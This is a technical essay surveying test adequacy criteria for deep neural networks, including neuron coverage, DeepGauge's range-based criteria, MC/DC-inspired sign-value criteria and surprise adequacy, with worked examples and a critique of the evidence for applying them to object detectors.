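# Test adequacy criteria for deep neural networks and whether they transfer to object detection

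## What test adequacy means and how an object detector differs from a classifier

A test adequacy criterion is a rule or score for deciding whether a test suite, the set of inputs used to test a system, is good enough for its purpose. Software engineers have used such criteria since the 1970s, and since 2017 researchers have proposed many more for neural networks, the trained models behind most modern image recognition. They tried nearly all of these first on image classifiers, which assign one label to a whole picture. Many systems that act in the physical world, such as driver assistance, depend instead on object detectors, which find objects in a picture and give each a position and a label.

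When a model passes its tests, we still need to know whether the tests were adequate. Suppose a team runs a pedestrian detector on 5,000 labelled street images and it finds almost everyone. If all the images show clear daylight, a detector that is useless at night could get the same result. An adequacy criterion measures the test suite rather than the model, and so indicates how far the accuracy figure can be trusted.

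### Adequacy in ordinary software

*Software Unit Test Coverage and Adequacy* (Zhu, Hall and May, 1997) traces the idea of test adequacy to John Goodenough and Susan Gerhart, who in the mid-1970s wanted a criterion strong enough that a program passing an adequate test would contain no errors. Such a criterion needs two properties. All suites that satisfy it must give the same verdict on the program, and for every error, at least one satisfying suite must reveal it. Other researchers soon recognised that no computable criterion has both properties. Testers have used approximations since then, and Zhu and colleagues concede that exactly how any particular criterion relates to the correctness of the tested program remains unclear.

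The simplest approximation is statement coverage, the share of a program's executable statements that the suite runs at least once. *A Practical Tutorial on Modified Condition/Decision Coverage* (Hayhurst, Veerhusen and colleagues, 2001) uses two lines of code to show how little this guarantees. The first line divides z by x if x is greater than 1 and y equals 0. The second adds 1 to z if z equals 2 or y is greater than 1. A single test with x = 2, y = 0 and z = 4 runs every statement, changing z to 2 and then to 3. If the programmer had typed "or" instead of "and" in the first line, the same test would still run every statement and end with z = 3. Statement coverage would be 100%, but the program would contain a fault (an underlying defect) and the test would produce no failure (a wrong output on a particular input).

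Modified condition/decision coverage (MC/DC) requires tests showing that each condition in a decision can change the outcome by itself. A decision is a true-or-false expression such as "A or B", and its conditions are A and B. For "A or B", three tests are enough: both false, only A true, and only B true. Changing either A or B to true from the both-false case changes the result. Without the test where only B is true, the remaining tests would give the same results for "A or B" as for "A" alone.

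MC/DC requires far fewer tests than trying every combination of inputs. A decision with n inputs needs at least n + 1 tests, rather than 2ⁿ. With 36 inputs, the minimum is 37 tests, while testing every combination would take roughly 69 billion tests and nearly 22 years at 100 tests a second. Hayhurst and colleagues cite airborne software containing expressions with that many inputs. The aviation guidance of the time, DO-178B, required MC/DC for level A software, the most critical category. NASA's software handbook lists the automotive standard ISO 26262 as having a similar requirement at its strictest level.

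Aviation engineers write tests from the requirements, then measure structural coverage. If the tests never run a line of code, an engineer can read that line to find out why. A requirement may have no test, or the code may do something no requirement calls for.

### Why a neural network has no branches to cover

A neural network consists of layers of neurons. Each neuron multiplies the outputs of the previous layer by learned numbers called weights, adds the products and a constant, and passes the sum through an activation function to produce its output, or activation. The most common activation function, ReLU, leaves positive sums unchanged and replaces negative sums with zero. Training adjusts the weights until the network's final outputs fit the labels of a training set, a large collection of examples with known answers.

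*A Survey of Safety and Trustworthiness of Deep Neural Networks* (Huang, Kroening and colleagues, 2018) includes a toy network in which the input (0, 1) produces the sums 1, −2 and 1 in the first hidden layer. ReLU turns these into 1, 0 and 1. The next layer's sums are 3, −2 and 8, which become 3, 0 and 8. Any other input would go through the same multiplications and additions in the same order, with different numbers. A single image therefore runs practically every statement of the program that implements a standard network, so statement coverage is complete after one test. What the network has learned is stored in its weights, which contain no branches for a tester to exercise.

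ReLU does choose between two cases, and neuron coverage, the first criterion for networks, uses a similar distinction. It counts the neurons whose activation exceeds a set threshold on at least one test input. Yuan, Pang and Wang (2021) argue in *Revisiting Neuron Coverage for DNN Testing* that a neuron is a poor substitute for a program statement. A neuron below the threshold can still influence the prediction, whereas a statement that does not run has no effect on that run. Neurons in the same layer also tend to rise and fall together, so counting them one by one ignores that they compute jointly.

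Huang and colleagues adapt the older definition of adequacy to neural networks as a function that takes a network, a set of test objectives and a test suite and returns a number from 0 to 1. The definition does not specify where the objectives come from. In ordinary software they come from the code or the specification, but for a network they have to be invented, and families of criteria differ mostly in which objectives they use.

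### Properties of a coverage criterion

A coverage criterion is an adequacy criterion that lists targets and reports the share of them a suite has reached. Kim, Humbatova and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting "Revisiting Neuron Coverage for DNN Testing"*, hold that any such criterion needs three properties:

- Adding tests never lowers the score. In symbols, if suite X is contained in suite Y, then f(X) ≤ f(Y). This is monotonicity.
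- The order in which the tests run makes no difference.
- The score has a known maximum, so that a tester can tell when to stop.

Counting targets secures all three properties almost automatically, because a target once reached stays reached and the list of targets is finite. Scores that measure how widely a network's outputs spread don't guarantee these properties, as Kim and colleagues show with the variance of a single neuron. Two tests that give outputs of +10 and −10 have a variance of 100. Adding two tests with outputs of +5 and −5 lowers the variance to 62.5, even though the suite still contains the first two tests. Ignoring any test that would lower the score prevents this drop, but it makes the score depend on the order of the tests. The score rises from 25 to 62.5 if the ±5 tests come first, but stays at 100 if the ±10 tests come first.

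The example targets a score that Yuan and colleagues proposed along with eight design requirements. These include describing a neuron's continuous output precisely and needing no hand-set parameters, but not monotonicity. Yuan and colleagues defend the score by arguing that coverage of a network is not comparable to coverage of a program, and that developers should raise the score as high as they can. Kim and colleagues reply that developers then cannot know when to stop. Their objection seems right for anything called coverage, but a spread score may still be useful for other purposes.

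A known maximum can also mislead, because it may count targets that no input can reach. Elaine Weyuker studied a demanding criterion that follows each variable from where a program sets it to where the program uses it, and found that about half of the paths it required (49% and 56% in two groups of programs) were impossible to execute. The problem is worse for a neural network, since an artificially distorted image may reach a target that no camera image would.

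Textbooks differ on whether the tests must also pass. Pezzè and Young (2007) say a suite satisfies a criterion only if every test passes. Weyuker argued against this condition because adding a failing test would make an adequate suite inadequate, which breaks monotonicity. Only her position works for neural networks, because almost every useful model gets some test images wrong, and under the stricter rule no suite containing those images could be adequate.

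### Four uses of a criterion

Researchers put adequacy criteria to four uses that make different demands, and a criterion can do well at one and fail at another.

Zhu and colleagues point out that any score becomes a stopping rule for testing once somebody picks a minimum value. Justifying that value is harder, because it takes evidence that test suites scoring above it leave fewer faults undiscovered than suites scoring below it.

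When a criterion is used to compare two test suites, only their ranking matters, and neither suite has to be complete. *Guidelines for Coverage-Based Comparisons of Non-Adequate Test Suites*, by Gligoric, Groce and colleagues, describes such comparisons as frequent in testing research, often as a way to compare the tools that produced the suites. Under a monotone criterion, adding tests never lowers a suite's score, so a larger suite may score higher just because it has more tests.

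Coverage scores can also guide the generation of new tests. *Coverage-Guided Testing for Deep Learning Models* (Guo, Tao and colleagues, 2025), a survey of 89 papers, describes the usual loop. A tool takes a pool of seed images, alters one of them, runs the model on the result, and uses any gain in coverage to decide which images to alter next and how. It continues until coverage reaches a preset level or the computing budget runs out. The loop rests on the assumption that wider coverage makes errors more likely to turn up. Kim and colleagues grant that a score without a maximum can still guide this process. Speed is important because the tool recomputes the score for every altered image. Yuan and colleagues found that tests guided by the existing implementations spent over 80% of their time calculating coverage.

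**Choosing which inputs to label.** A car's camera can record far more images than a team can afford to annotate, so the team wants to pick the informative ones before labeling. This requires a score that differs between images, which some criteria don't provide. For instance, *k*-multisection coverage divides each neuron's normal range of outputs into *k* equal sections and counts the sections reached. One image places each neuron in just one section, so almost all images get the same score when measured individually, according to *DeepGini* (2019), a paper on ranking test inputs. The criterion may still distinguish between two whole test suites.

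### What a classifier returns and what a detector returns

A classifier returns one score for each class, so with ten classes its whole output is ten numbers. Its answer is the class with the highest score, and a tester judges that answer by comparing the predicted label with the correct one.

A detector returns a list whose length changes from image to image. *Testing Deep Learning Models for Image Analysis Using Object-Relevant Metamorphic Relations* (Tian, Ma and colleagues, 2019) describes each entry as a region of the image (usually a rectangle called a bounding box), a class label and a confidence value. An image may contain several objects of the same class, so the tester must first work out which entry belongs to which object. To extend their testing method from classifiers to detectors, Tian and colleagues had to compare single entries instead of whole outputs, which required an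 extra matching step. A detector can also be partly right, for example when it finds three pedestrians and misses a fourth, so it is unclear what should count as one failure.

Intersection over union (IoU) measures how well two boxes agree. It is the area the boxes share divided by the total area they cover, so it runs from 0 for boxes that do not overlap to 1 for identical boxes. If a detector places a 100 × 100 pixel box 20 pixels to the side of its correct position, the overlap is 8,000 pixels, the combined area is 12,000, and the IoU is about 0.67.

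Mean average precision (mAP) is the usual accuracy measure for detectors. A tester sets the minimum IoU, often 0.5, for a predicted box to match a labelled object of the same class. The tester then lowers the confidence cut-off step by step and plots precision (the share of reported boxes that match an object) against recall (the share of objects found). The area under that curve is the average precision for one class, and mAP is the mean over all classes.

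Many detectors first propose hundreds or thousands of boxes, often several for one object. Non-maximum suppression removes the duplicates. It keeps the box with the highest confidence, deletes every other box of the same class whose IoU with it exceeds a set limit, and repeats the process on the remaining boxes. When two people stand close together, it can delete the correct box for one of them, and the activations inside the network may not reflect this failure.

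*Metrics Reloaded* (Maier-Hein, Reinke and colleagues, 2022) is a framework for choosing accuracy measures in image analysis. It treats image classification and object detection as separate problem categories, and warns that every accuracy measure is only a proxy for what its users care about. For example, missing a pedestrian ten metres ahead lowers mAP no more than missing one on a distant pavement.

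### The benchmark datasets

Most of the evidence on adequacy criteria comes from three classification datasets. MNIST contains handwritten digits, CIFAR-10 contains small colour photographs of animals and vehicles, and ImageNet contains photographs from the web. COCO, a collection of everyday scenes, is a typical detection dataset.

| Dataset | Task | Typical image size in pixels | Classes | Labelled objects per image |
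|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | classification | 28 × 28, grey | 10 | one |
| CIFAR-10 | classification | 32 × 32, colour | 10 | one |
| ImageNet | classification | 224 × 224 after resizing, colour | 1,000 | usually one |
| COCO | detection | about 640 × 480, colour | 80 | 7.3 on average |

Tian and colleagues report that COCO test images contain an average of 7.3 objects. A COCO image of the usual size consists of more than 900,000 numbers, compared with 784 for an MNIST image. An MNIST digit also fills most of its frame, while a COCO scene can show a person, a dog and a half-hidden bicycle at different distances, with background between them that the detector should ignore.

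Guo and colleagues name generalisation across tasks and models as an open challenge for coverage methods. For object detectors, this means finding out whether a criterion designed for a single label per image can be computed, and keeps its meaning, when the output is a list of boxes. It also means finding out whether a test suite that scores higher on the criterion exposes more of the detector's faults.

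## Criteria that count which neurons a test suite activates

The earliest adequacy criteria for neural networks measure coverage of individual neurons. A tester runs the test suite through the model, records each neuron's output for every input, and counts how many neurons the suite activated or how many parts of their output ranges it covered. This requires access to the model's internal values but no labels.

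### Neuron coverage

Pei, Cao and colleagues (2017), in *DeepXplore*, introduced neuron coverage (NC) as a counterpart to code coverage. For a test suite *T* and a threshold *t*, with out(*n*, *x*) as the output of neuron *n* for input *x*, the score is:

NC(T) = (number of neurons *n* with out(*n*, *x*) > *t* for at least one *x* in *T*) / (number of neurons)

The printed formula has "for all *x*", but the experiments count a neuron as covered after a single activation, and later work does the same. Computing the score requires no training data.

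The argument for counting activated neurons is that different neurons learn to respond to different features, so a suite that never activates a neuron leaves part of what the network learned untested. Pei and colleagues give the example of a network that sorts pictures into cars and faces, with one neuron responding to noses and another to the colour red. Few ordinary pictures contain a red nose, so random testing will probably miss the error if the network mistakes a clown for a car.

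DeepXplore ran ten randomly chosen inputs through each of fifteen networks. The inputs always executed all of the code, but at a threshold of 0.75 they activated no more than a third of the neurons in any network, and only 0.3% in the large image classifier ResNet-50. This is weak evidence that neuron coverage is useful, since any score that varies will look more informative than one that is always 100%. The results for LeNet-5, a digit classifier with 268 neurons, are better evidence. Two images of the same digit shared about 74 active neurons on average, while two images of different digits shared only 46. Neuron coverage therefore does respond to what is in the image, although in this case the labels already record that information.

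Pei and colleagues also used the score to generate tests. Their tool takes several networks trained for the same task and an image that all of them place in class *c*. It then alters the image step by step to increase

Σ Fᵢ(x)[c] − λ₁ · Fⱼ(x)[c] + λ₂ · fₙ(x)

where the sum runs over all the networks except one, *j*. The first two terms push network *j* away from class *c* while holding the others there, so that the networks end up disagreeing. The last term raises the output of a neuron *n* that no test has activated yet. To see what coverage contributed, Pei and colleagues ran the tool on 2,000 digit images with λ₂ set to 0 and then to 1, and repeated this three times. Including coverage raised NC by only 1.1 to 1.3 percentage points. The generated images differed more from their starting images (by 7% to 30%, measured as total change in pixel values), but the tool found 10% to 14% fewer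 disagreements. Pei and colleagues read this as a gain in diversity, which they value above the raw count because many disagreements can share one cause. That may be right, but a larger change in pixels does not show that the causes were different.

### Using each neuron's training range

A single threshold treats all neurons alike. Ma, Juefei-Xu and colleagues (2018), in *DeepGauge*, object that neurons differ widely in their usual outputs. If a neuron never rises much above 0.1, no reasonable suite will cover it at a threshold of 0.5. They therefore run the whole training set through the network first and record each neuron's lowest and highest output, lowₙ and highₙ. Three of their criteria use this range:

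- ***k*-multisection neuron coverage** is the number of the range's *k* equal sections that the suite reaches, added up over all neurons and divided by *k* × |N|, where |N| is the number of neurons.
- **Neuron boundary coverage** looks outside the range. If U is the set of neurons that some input drives above highₙ, and L the set that some input drives below lowₙ, the score is (|U| + |L|) / (2 × |N|).
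- **Strong neuron activation coverage** considers only the upper side, so the score is |U| / |N|.

Top-*k* neuron coverage is the share of neurons whose activations rank among the *k* highest in their layer for at least one test input. It doesn't use the training set. A related criterion, top-*k* neuron patterns, counts the different combinations of top neurons that the suite produces across all layers, and it has no percentage form.

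The term "neuron" is ambiguous in an image network. A convolutional layer slides small filters across the picture, and each filter produces a grid of numbers. Both papers report 16,168 neurons for the classifier VGG-19, which is the total if each grid counts as one neuron.

### A worked example

Suppose a layer has four neurons, each with a training range of 0 to 1, and an activation function that allows negative outputs. The test suite has three inputs.

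| Input | Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 | Neuron 3 | Neuron 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.1 | 0.65 | 0.9 | 0.3 |
| B | 0.25 | 0.7 | 1.3 | 0.3 |
| C | 0.65 | 0.1 | 0.85 | −0.2 |

With a threshold of 0.5, neurons 1, 2 and 3 each exceed it at least once and neuron 4 never does, so neuron coverage is 3/4.

For *k*-multisection coverage with five sections, each section is 0.2 wide. Neuron 1 reaches three sections, with values of 0.1, 0.25 and 0.65. Neuron 2 reaches two, because 0.65 and 0.7 share a section. Neuron 3 reaches only the top section, because 1.3 lies outside the range, and neuron 4 reaches one. In total, the tests cover 7 of the 20 sections.

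Input B drives neuron 3 above its range and input C drives neuron 4 below its range, so boundary coverage is 2/8. Strong activation coverage counts only neurons driven above their range, so it is 1/4.

| Criterion | Taken from the training set | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Neuron coverage, threshold 0.5 | nothing | 3/4 |
| *k*-multisection, *k* = 5 | each neuron's minimum and maximum | 7/20 |
| Boundary | each neuron's minimum and maximum | 2/8 |
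| Strong activation | each neuron's maximum | 1/4 |
| Top-*k*, *k* = 1 | nothing | 1/4 |
| Top-*k*, *k* = 2 | nothing | 3/4 |

A test suite's score depends as much on the settings as on the choice of criterion. With a threshold of 0.25, the suite covers all four neurons, so neuron coverage is 4/4. When the threshold is raised to 0.75, the same suite covers only neuron 3, and neuron coverage falls to 1/4.

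When the layers of a network have different output ranges, Pei and colleagues rescale each layer separately for each input, so that the lowest output becomes 0 and the highest becomes 1. Neuron 2 then scores 0.69 for input A and 0.43 for input B, even though its actual output was higher for B. At a threshold of 0.5, only A activates the neuron. Ma and colleagues criticise the rescaling because the same scaled value means different things for different inputs.

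Training ranges avoid that problem but depend on extreme values. If one more training image had produced an output of 1.4 on neuron 3, that neuron's range would run from 0 to 1.4 and include input B's output. Strong activation coverage would drop from 1/4 to 0, boundary coverage would drop from 2/8 to 1/8, and *k*-multisection coverage would rise from 7/20 to 8/20, without any change to the test suite or the model.

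### Criteria modelled on MC/DC

None of these scores measures whether one neuron affects another. *Structural Test Coverage Criteria for Deep Neural Networks* (Sun, Huang and colleagues) addresses this by adapting MC/DC, the aviation criterion that requires tests to show each condition changing a decision by itself. It treats a neuron as the decision and the neurons feeding it from the previous layer as the conditions. To cover a pair of neurons in adjacent layers, a test suite needs two inputs between which both neurons change.

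A neuron can change sign, meaning that its sum before ReLU goes from negative to non-negative or back, which switches the neuron on or off. It can also change value, meaning that its output moves by an amount the tester considers significant. Combining these two kinds of change gives four criteria.

| Criterion | First neuron | Neuron in the next layer |
|---|---|---|
| Sign-sign (SS) | switches, while the rest of its layer keeps its signs | switches |
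| Value-sign (VS) | changes in value, while no neuron in its layer switches | switches |
| Sign-value (SV) | switches, while the rest of its layer keeps its signs | changes in value without switching |
| Value-value (VV) | changes in value, while no neuron in its layer switches | changes in value without switching |

The score is the share of all such pairs that the suite covers. Computing it requires no training data, but the tester must choose how large a change in value counts as significant. In their experiments, Sun and colleagues required the second neuron's value to at least double for SV and to grow at least fivefold for VV. They also allow groups of neurons in place of single ones.

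Their example of SS coverage uses a small network with two inputs. The input (0.1, 0) gives the first hidden layer the sums 0.4, 0 and −0.1, and the input (0, −1) gives it −1, 2 and −1. Only the first neuron's sum changes sign, because zero counts as positive. In the next layer, the first neuron's sum also changes sign, from 0.8 to −14, so this pair of neurons counts as covered.

This is weaker evidence of cause and effect than MC/DC provides. The −14 comes entirely from the second neuron, whose output rises from 0 to 2 and feeds the next layer with a weight of −7. If only the first neuron had switched off, the next layer's sum would have been 0 and no sign would have changed. Holding the other conditions in a Boolean expression fixed rules them out as the cause of a changed result, but neurons that keep their signs can still change their values, so SS coverage can attribute an effect to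 the wrong neuron.

SS coverage is still more demanding than neuron coverage with a threshold of zero. Sun and colleagues prove that a suite with 100% SS coverage activates every neuron at least once, since a neuron that switches must be active for one of the two inputs. SS coverage also has far more targets. A network with hidden layers of 67, 22 and 63 neurons has 152 hidden neurons but 2,860 pairs of neurons in adjacent hidden layers.

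Test inputs usually have to be built specifically to reach these targets. In the preprint of *Testing Deep Neural Networks*, Sun, Huang and colleagues (2018) trained ten small digit classifiers and used linear programming to construct the tests. SS coverage ranged from 86.7% to 100%, and 5.8% to 18.9% of the test pairs contained an adversarial example, an input altered slightly so that the model gives a different answer. These rates depend on the search as well as the criterion, because the search looked for the smallest alteration that would cover each pair, which favours adversarial examples.

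Existing images do much worse. *Towards Understanding Deep Learning Model in Image Recognition via Coverage Test* (Li, Mao and colleagues, 2025) measured the four criteria on three LeNet digit classifiers with up to 6,400 inputs. SS coverage ended at 6%, 36% and 12%. VV coverage of the smallest network reached 100% within the first 100 inputs, so more inputs could not raise it, although SS coverage of that network stayed very low.

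### Combinations, paths and important neurons

Later criteria mostly change which groups of neurons they count. Guo and colleagues describe several in their survey.

DeepCT considers combinations of neurons within a layer, following a method from ordinary software testing that tries every combination of a few settings at a time. The four-neuron example has six pairs of neurons, each with four on/off combinations, which makes 24 targets. With a threshold of 0.5, the three inputs reach 11 of them. Inputs A and B switch on the same neurons, so B reaches no additional targets. A layer of 100 neurons has 19,800 targets for pairs and about 1.3 million for triples.

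DeepPath follows sequences of neurons across layers and counts the on-off patterns that tests produce along them. The numbers grow even faster here, since three layers of 100 neurons contain a million sequences. Most of these probably have little to do with any particular decision.

Other criteria measure coverage of only the neurons considered important. DeepImportance identifies them with layer-wise relevance propagation, which traces a prediction backwards through the network and estimates each neuron's contribution to it. It selects the most important neurons, clusters the outputs they produced on the training data, and counts how many combinations of clusters the test suite reaches. Six important neurons with three clusters each would give 3⁶ = 729 combinations. Neuron path coverage (NPC) uses the same technique to connect important neurons into "critical decision paths". One version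 counts the paths that a suite exercises, and another measures how fully the suite explores the neuron outputs along each path. DeepKnowledge (2024) focuses on neurons whose learned features carry over when the data shift away from the training distribution, and scores a suite by how well it exercises them.

Selecting neurons this way seems more sensible than counting all of them, but the score then depends on the relevance method, the number of neurons kept and the clustering result, and also on the training set, as before.

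### What adversarial inputs do to the scores

The main evidence in *DeepGauge* comes from adversarial images. Ma and colleagues altered all 10,000 MNIST test images with each of four attack methods and added each altered set to the original one. They did the same with 5,000 ImageNet images, for which only three of the attacks ran successfully. The table gives some of the results in per cent. JSMA, BIM and CW are attack methods, and *k* is 10,000 in the first row.

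| Criterion | LeNet-4, original | with JSMA | with CW | VGG-19, original | with BIM | with CW |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *k*-multisection | 39.7 | 52.3 | 50.1 | 13.5 | 19.1 | 18.5 |
| Boundary | 9.1 | 16.2 | 10.5 | 2.8 | 7.4 | 2.9 |
| Strong activation | 13.5 | 27.7 | 13.5 | 4.6 | 9.8 | 4.7 |
| Top-1 | 62.2 | 66.2 | 64.9 | 58.8 | 68.1 | 68.7 |

Most scores rise, but neuron coverage, which Ma and colleagues computed at four thresholds for comparison, hardly changes. They conclude that their criteria detect differences in the network's internal behavior on ordinary and adversarial inputs that neuron coverage does not, and that raising the scores could improve fault detection to some extent.

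The first conclusion is partly right. Boundary and strong activation coverage do detect some attacks, and adding ordinary test images would be unlikely to double their values. But the combined suites are twice as large as the originals, and no criterion that counts targets can fall when tests are added. Comparing the combined suites with suites enlarged by the same number of unaltered images would settle the matter, but that comparison is missing.

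The size of the suite clearly affects some of the scores. One image puts each neuron in at most one section, so 5,000 ImageNet images can reach at most half of a neuron's 10,000 sections, whatever they show. Adding 5,000 altered images raises that maximum to 100%. Suite size affects the count of top-*k* patterns even more clearly. On VGG-19, the 5,000 original images produced 4,999 different patterns, and adding 5,000 images altered by the BIM attack raised the count to 9,998. Nearly every image has its own pattern in a network this large, so the score amounts to a count of the images.

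The CW results also fit poorly with the second conclusion. Ma and colleagues describe CW as arguably the most effective of the four attacks given the small size of its changes, yet adding its images did not change the strong activation coverage of LeNet-4. A tester relying on that score would have had no reason to add them. Ma and colleagues suggest that CW causes smaller changes inside the network.

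Even when inputs built to cause failures raise a score, it does not follow that suites with higher scores find more failures. A strange image could push neurons outside their training range without exposing a fault in the model, and a photograph that the model gets wrong could leave every neuron inside its range. Ma and colleagues concede that higher coverage need not reveal new defects. Later studies directly tested whether coverage is linked to faults.

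### Saturation, independence and depth

Neuron coverage can reach its maximum very quickly. Pei and colleagues' tool generated a suite with 100% neuron coverage from nine digit images in about seven seconds. For ImageNet, it needed 35 starting images and about 45 seconds. They excluded the fully connected layers, where some neurons were very hard to activate, so full coverage can be trivial to reach in one part of a network and nearly impossible in another. The complete test set for their PDF malware detectors also reached 100%. Neuron coverage can't be used to rank suites that have all reached the maximum.

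Using more sections per neuron delays saturation. Li and colleagues measured *k*-multisection coverage on three ResNet classifiers using ordinary CIFAR-10 test images, and it was above 99% with 10 sections per neuron but about 58% with 10,000. More sections also make the score more sensitive to the number of tests, as in the ImageNet case, and I know of no principle in this literature for choosing the number of sections.

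Boundary coverage has the opposite problem. ReLU never outputs less than zero, so if a neuron's training minimum is already zero, no input can reach the lower of its two targets. Inputs can reach the upper target, but it isn't obvious that they should, since ordinary inputs resembling the training data should mostly stay inside the range. Testers must also choose how far outside the range an output has to fall to count. When Ma and colleagues moved the limit outwards by half a standard deviation of each neuron's training outputs, strong activation coverage of LeNet-4 on the original tests fell from 13.5% to 1.4%.

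Pei and colleagues justify counting neurons one at a time by citing findings that each neuron tends to extract its own feature independently. Yet their clown example depends on the nose neuron and the red neuron activating together. An ordinary face activates the first and a red car activates the second, so a suite can cover both neurons without containing a clown. Dividing each neuron's range into finer sections does not solve this problem. If two neurons have five sections each, five inputs can cover all 10 sections by placing both neurons in section 1, then both in section 2, and so on, but they reach only 5 of the 25 possible combinations. Neural coverage (NLC), a later score based on how the neurons of a layer vary together, is meant to address this problem, among others.

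Finally, the same score means different things for different networks. Li and colleagues compared ten classifiers with 5 to 54 layers, using the MNIST test set for the LeNets and the CIFAR-10 test set for the others. Neuron coverage at a threshold of 0.75 was as follows:

| Family | Layers | Neuron coverage |
|---|---|---|
| LeNet | 5, 6, 7 | 24%, 59%, 67% |
| VGG | 11, 13, 16, 19 | 48%, 47%, 46%, 42% |
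| ResNet | 21, 37, 54 | 75%, 72%, 59% |

Li and colleagues report that neuron coverage decreases as depth increases. Their figures support this for VGG and ResNet at high thresholds, but in the LeNets coverage rises with depth. At a threshold of 0.3, the pattern also disappears in the ResNets, and all three score above 99%. The deeper LeNets also have more neurons in total, so it is hard to say how much of the difference is due to depth. The study should be read with some caution, because its top-*k* scores for the smallest LeNet fall from 96% to 29% as *k* rises from 5 to 35. This should be impossible under Ma and colleagues' definition, since a neuron among the top 5 is also among the top 35.

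Even so, the differences are large enough to change whether a test set counts as adequate. If a team required 70% neuron coverage at a threshold of 0.75, the same CIFAR-10 test set would be adequate for the 21-layer ResNet but inadequate for the 54-layer one.

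## Criteria that measure distance and spread in activation space

A criterion that counts neurons does not measure distance. A test that pushes a neuron slightly above its training range covers the same target as one that pushes it to ten times its usual maximum. Later criteria treat a layer's outputs as a point in space. Surprise adequacy measures how far a test input's point lies from those of the training data, while neural coverage (NLC) measures how widely a test suite's points spread.

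### Surprise adequacy

In *Guiding Deep Learning System Testing using Surprise Adequacy*, Kim, Feldt and Yoo (2018) proposed scoring each input by how unfamiliar the model's response to it is. They reason that a model is more likely to make mistakes on inputs unlike its training data. But an input can be too strange to be worth testing, such as a traffic sign shown to an animal classifier. They therefore want a test suite whose inputs range from familiar to quite unfamiliar.

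The calculation compares activation traces. An activation trace is the list of outputs that one input produces in a chosen layer, so in a layer of 128 neurons it is a point in a 128-dimensional space. The tester runs the whole training set through the trained model and stores every trace. For a new input, the tester records its trace and predicted class, then compares the trace with those of the training inputs that the model put in the same class. The new input doesn't need a label because the comparison uses the predicted class. Comparing within a class can表 reveal that an image is a strange example of a cat even if it looks ordinary next to the training set as a whole.

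**Likelihood-based surprise adequacy (LSA)** estimates how densely the training traces fill the area around the new one. It places a small bell-shaped bump on each stored trace and averages the heights of all the bumps at the new point, a method called kernel density estimation:

f(x) = (1 / |T|) · Σ K(α(x) − α(xᵢ))

LSA(x) = −log f(x)

Here α(x) is the trace of input *x*, the sum runs over the training inputs xᵢ in the set *T*, and *K* is the bump. With natural logarithms, a density of 0.01 gives an LSA of 4.6 and a density of 0.0001 gives 9.2. A density can exceed 1, so LSA can be negative. The tester has to choose the width of the bumps and usually removes neurons whose outputs hardly vary, because these neurons can make the density estimate fail.

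**Distance-based surprise adequacy (DSA)** is a ratio of two distances. The first, dist_a, runs from the new trace to the nearest training trace of the same predicted class. The second, dist_b, runs from that training trace to the nearest training trace of any other class.

DSA(x) = distₐ / dist_b

If the first distance is 1 and the second is 4, DSA is 0.25. Another input at a distance of 3 from the same training trace would have a DSA of 0.75.

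Dividing by dist_b expresses the distance relative to the gap between classes, but the ratio does not show whether the input lies toward the other class or away from it. Suppose the only nearby training trace of the predicted class is at 0 on a line and the nearest trace of another class is at 4. Inputs at +1 and −1 both score 0.25, although the first is 3 away from the other class and the second is 5 away. DSA also requires classes, so Kim and colleagues do not use it for models that predict a steering angle.

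They later added a third version, MDSA, in an industrial study of image segmentation. It uses the Mahalanobis distance, which measures how far a point lies from the mean of a distribution relative to the distribution's spread. For a single neuron with a mean output of 5 and a standard deviation of 2, an output of 9 is 2 units away. For a whole layer, the formula is:

MDSA(x) = √( (α(x) − μ)ᵀ C⁻¹ (α(x) − μ) )

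Here μ is the mean training trace and *C* is the covariance matrix, a table of how the neurons' outputs vary together. After computing both, the tester can score a new input without the individual training traces.

### From surprise values to surprise coverage

These values describe single inputs. To score a whole suite, the tester chooses lower and upper bounds for surprise and divides the range between them into *n* equal intervals. Surprise coverage is the share of intervals that contain the surprise value of at least one test input.

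Suppose five inputs have DSA values of 0.25, 0.35, 0.75, 1.3 and 2.6. The lower bound is 0 and there are ten intervals. The score depends on the upper bound as follows:

| Upper bound | Width of each interval | Intervals reached | Surprise coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.2 | 3 | 30% |
| 3 | 0.3 | 5 | 50% |
| 10 | 1 | 3 | 30% |

With an upper bound of 2, the first two inputs share an interval and the last falls outside the range. With an upper bound of 10, every input falls within the range, but the first three share an interval.

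Surprise has no maximum, but surprise coverage has all three properties of a coverage criterion once the bounds are fixed. Each input covers at most one interval, so a suite needs at least 1,000 inputs to cover 1,000 intervals.

The tester sets the bounds by hand. The upper bounds for LSA in *Evaluating Surprise Adequacy for Deep Learning System Testing* (Kim, Feldt and Yoo, 2023) range from 0 for one steering model to 3,200 for a CIFAR-100 classifier. For Dave-2, another steering model, Kim, Feldt and Yoo lowered the upper bound from 150 in 2018 to 80 in 2023, with the same layer and number of intervals. Likelihood-based coverage of the original test images rose from 30.0% to 38.8%. The software versions also differed, so the bound may not explain the whole change. But a requirement such as "60% surprise coverage" means little unless it also specifies the bounds.

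### What the evaluation from digits to driving found

The 2023 study covers five image classifiers and two steering models. The classification datasets are MNIST, CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100, ImageNet and SVHN, a collection of house numbers from street photographs. The steering models, Dave-2 and Chauffeur, predict a car's steering wheel angle from camera images.

Kim and colleagues first sorted each classifier's test images by surprise and measured accuracy on increasingly large groups of them. Accuracy was lower among the more surprising images, and this also held on ImageNet. The result is useful evidence for using surprise to choose individual images to label, because the study used ordinary test images and real errors. It does not show that a test suite covering more intervals of surprise finds more faults.

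They also tested whether surprise separates ordinary images from adversarial ones. They report the area under the ROC curve (AUC), which is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for perfect separation. The results depended heavily on the version of surprise and on the attack. On one layer of the CIFAR-10 classifier, the AUC for two attack methods was:

| Version | BIM-B | C&W |
|---|---|---|
| LSA | 0.996 | 0.503 |
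| DSA | 0.656 | 0.799 |
| MDSA | 0.993 | 0.489 |

LSA and MDSA separated almost all the BIM-B images but did no better than guessing on C&W. DSA did worse on BIM-B and much better on C&W. DSA also ranked individual images differently from LSA. On the CIFAR-10 test set, their rank correlation was only 0.10, compared with 0.85 between LSA and MDSA. Kim and colleagues recommend MDSA for general use because it needs the least computation, but these results suggest that MDSA can miss inputs that DSA would flag.

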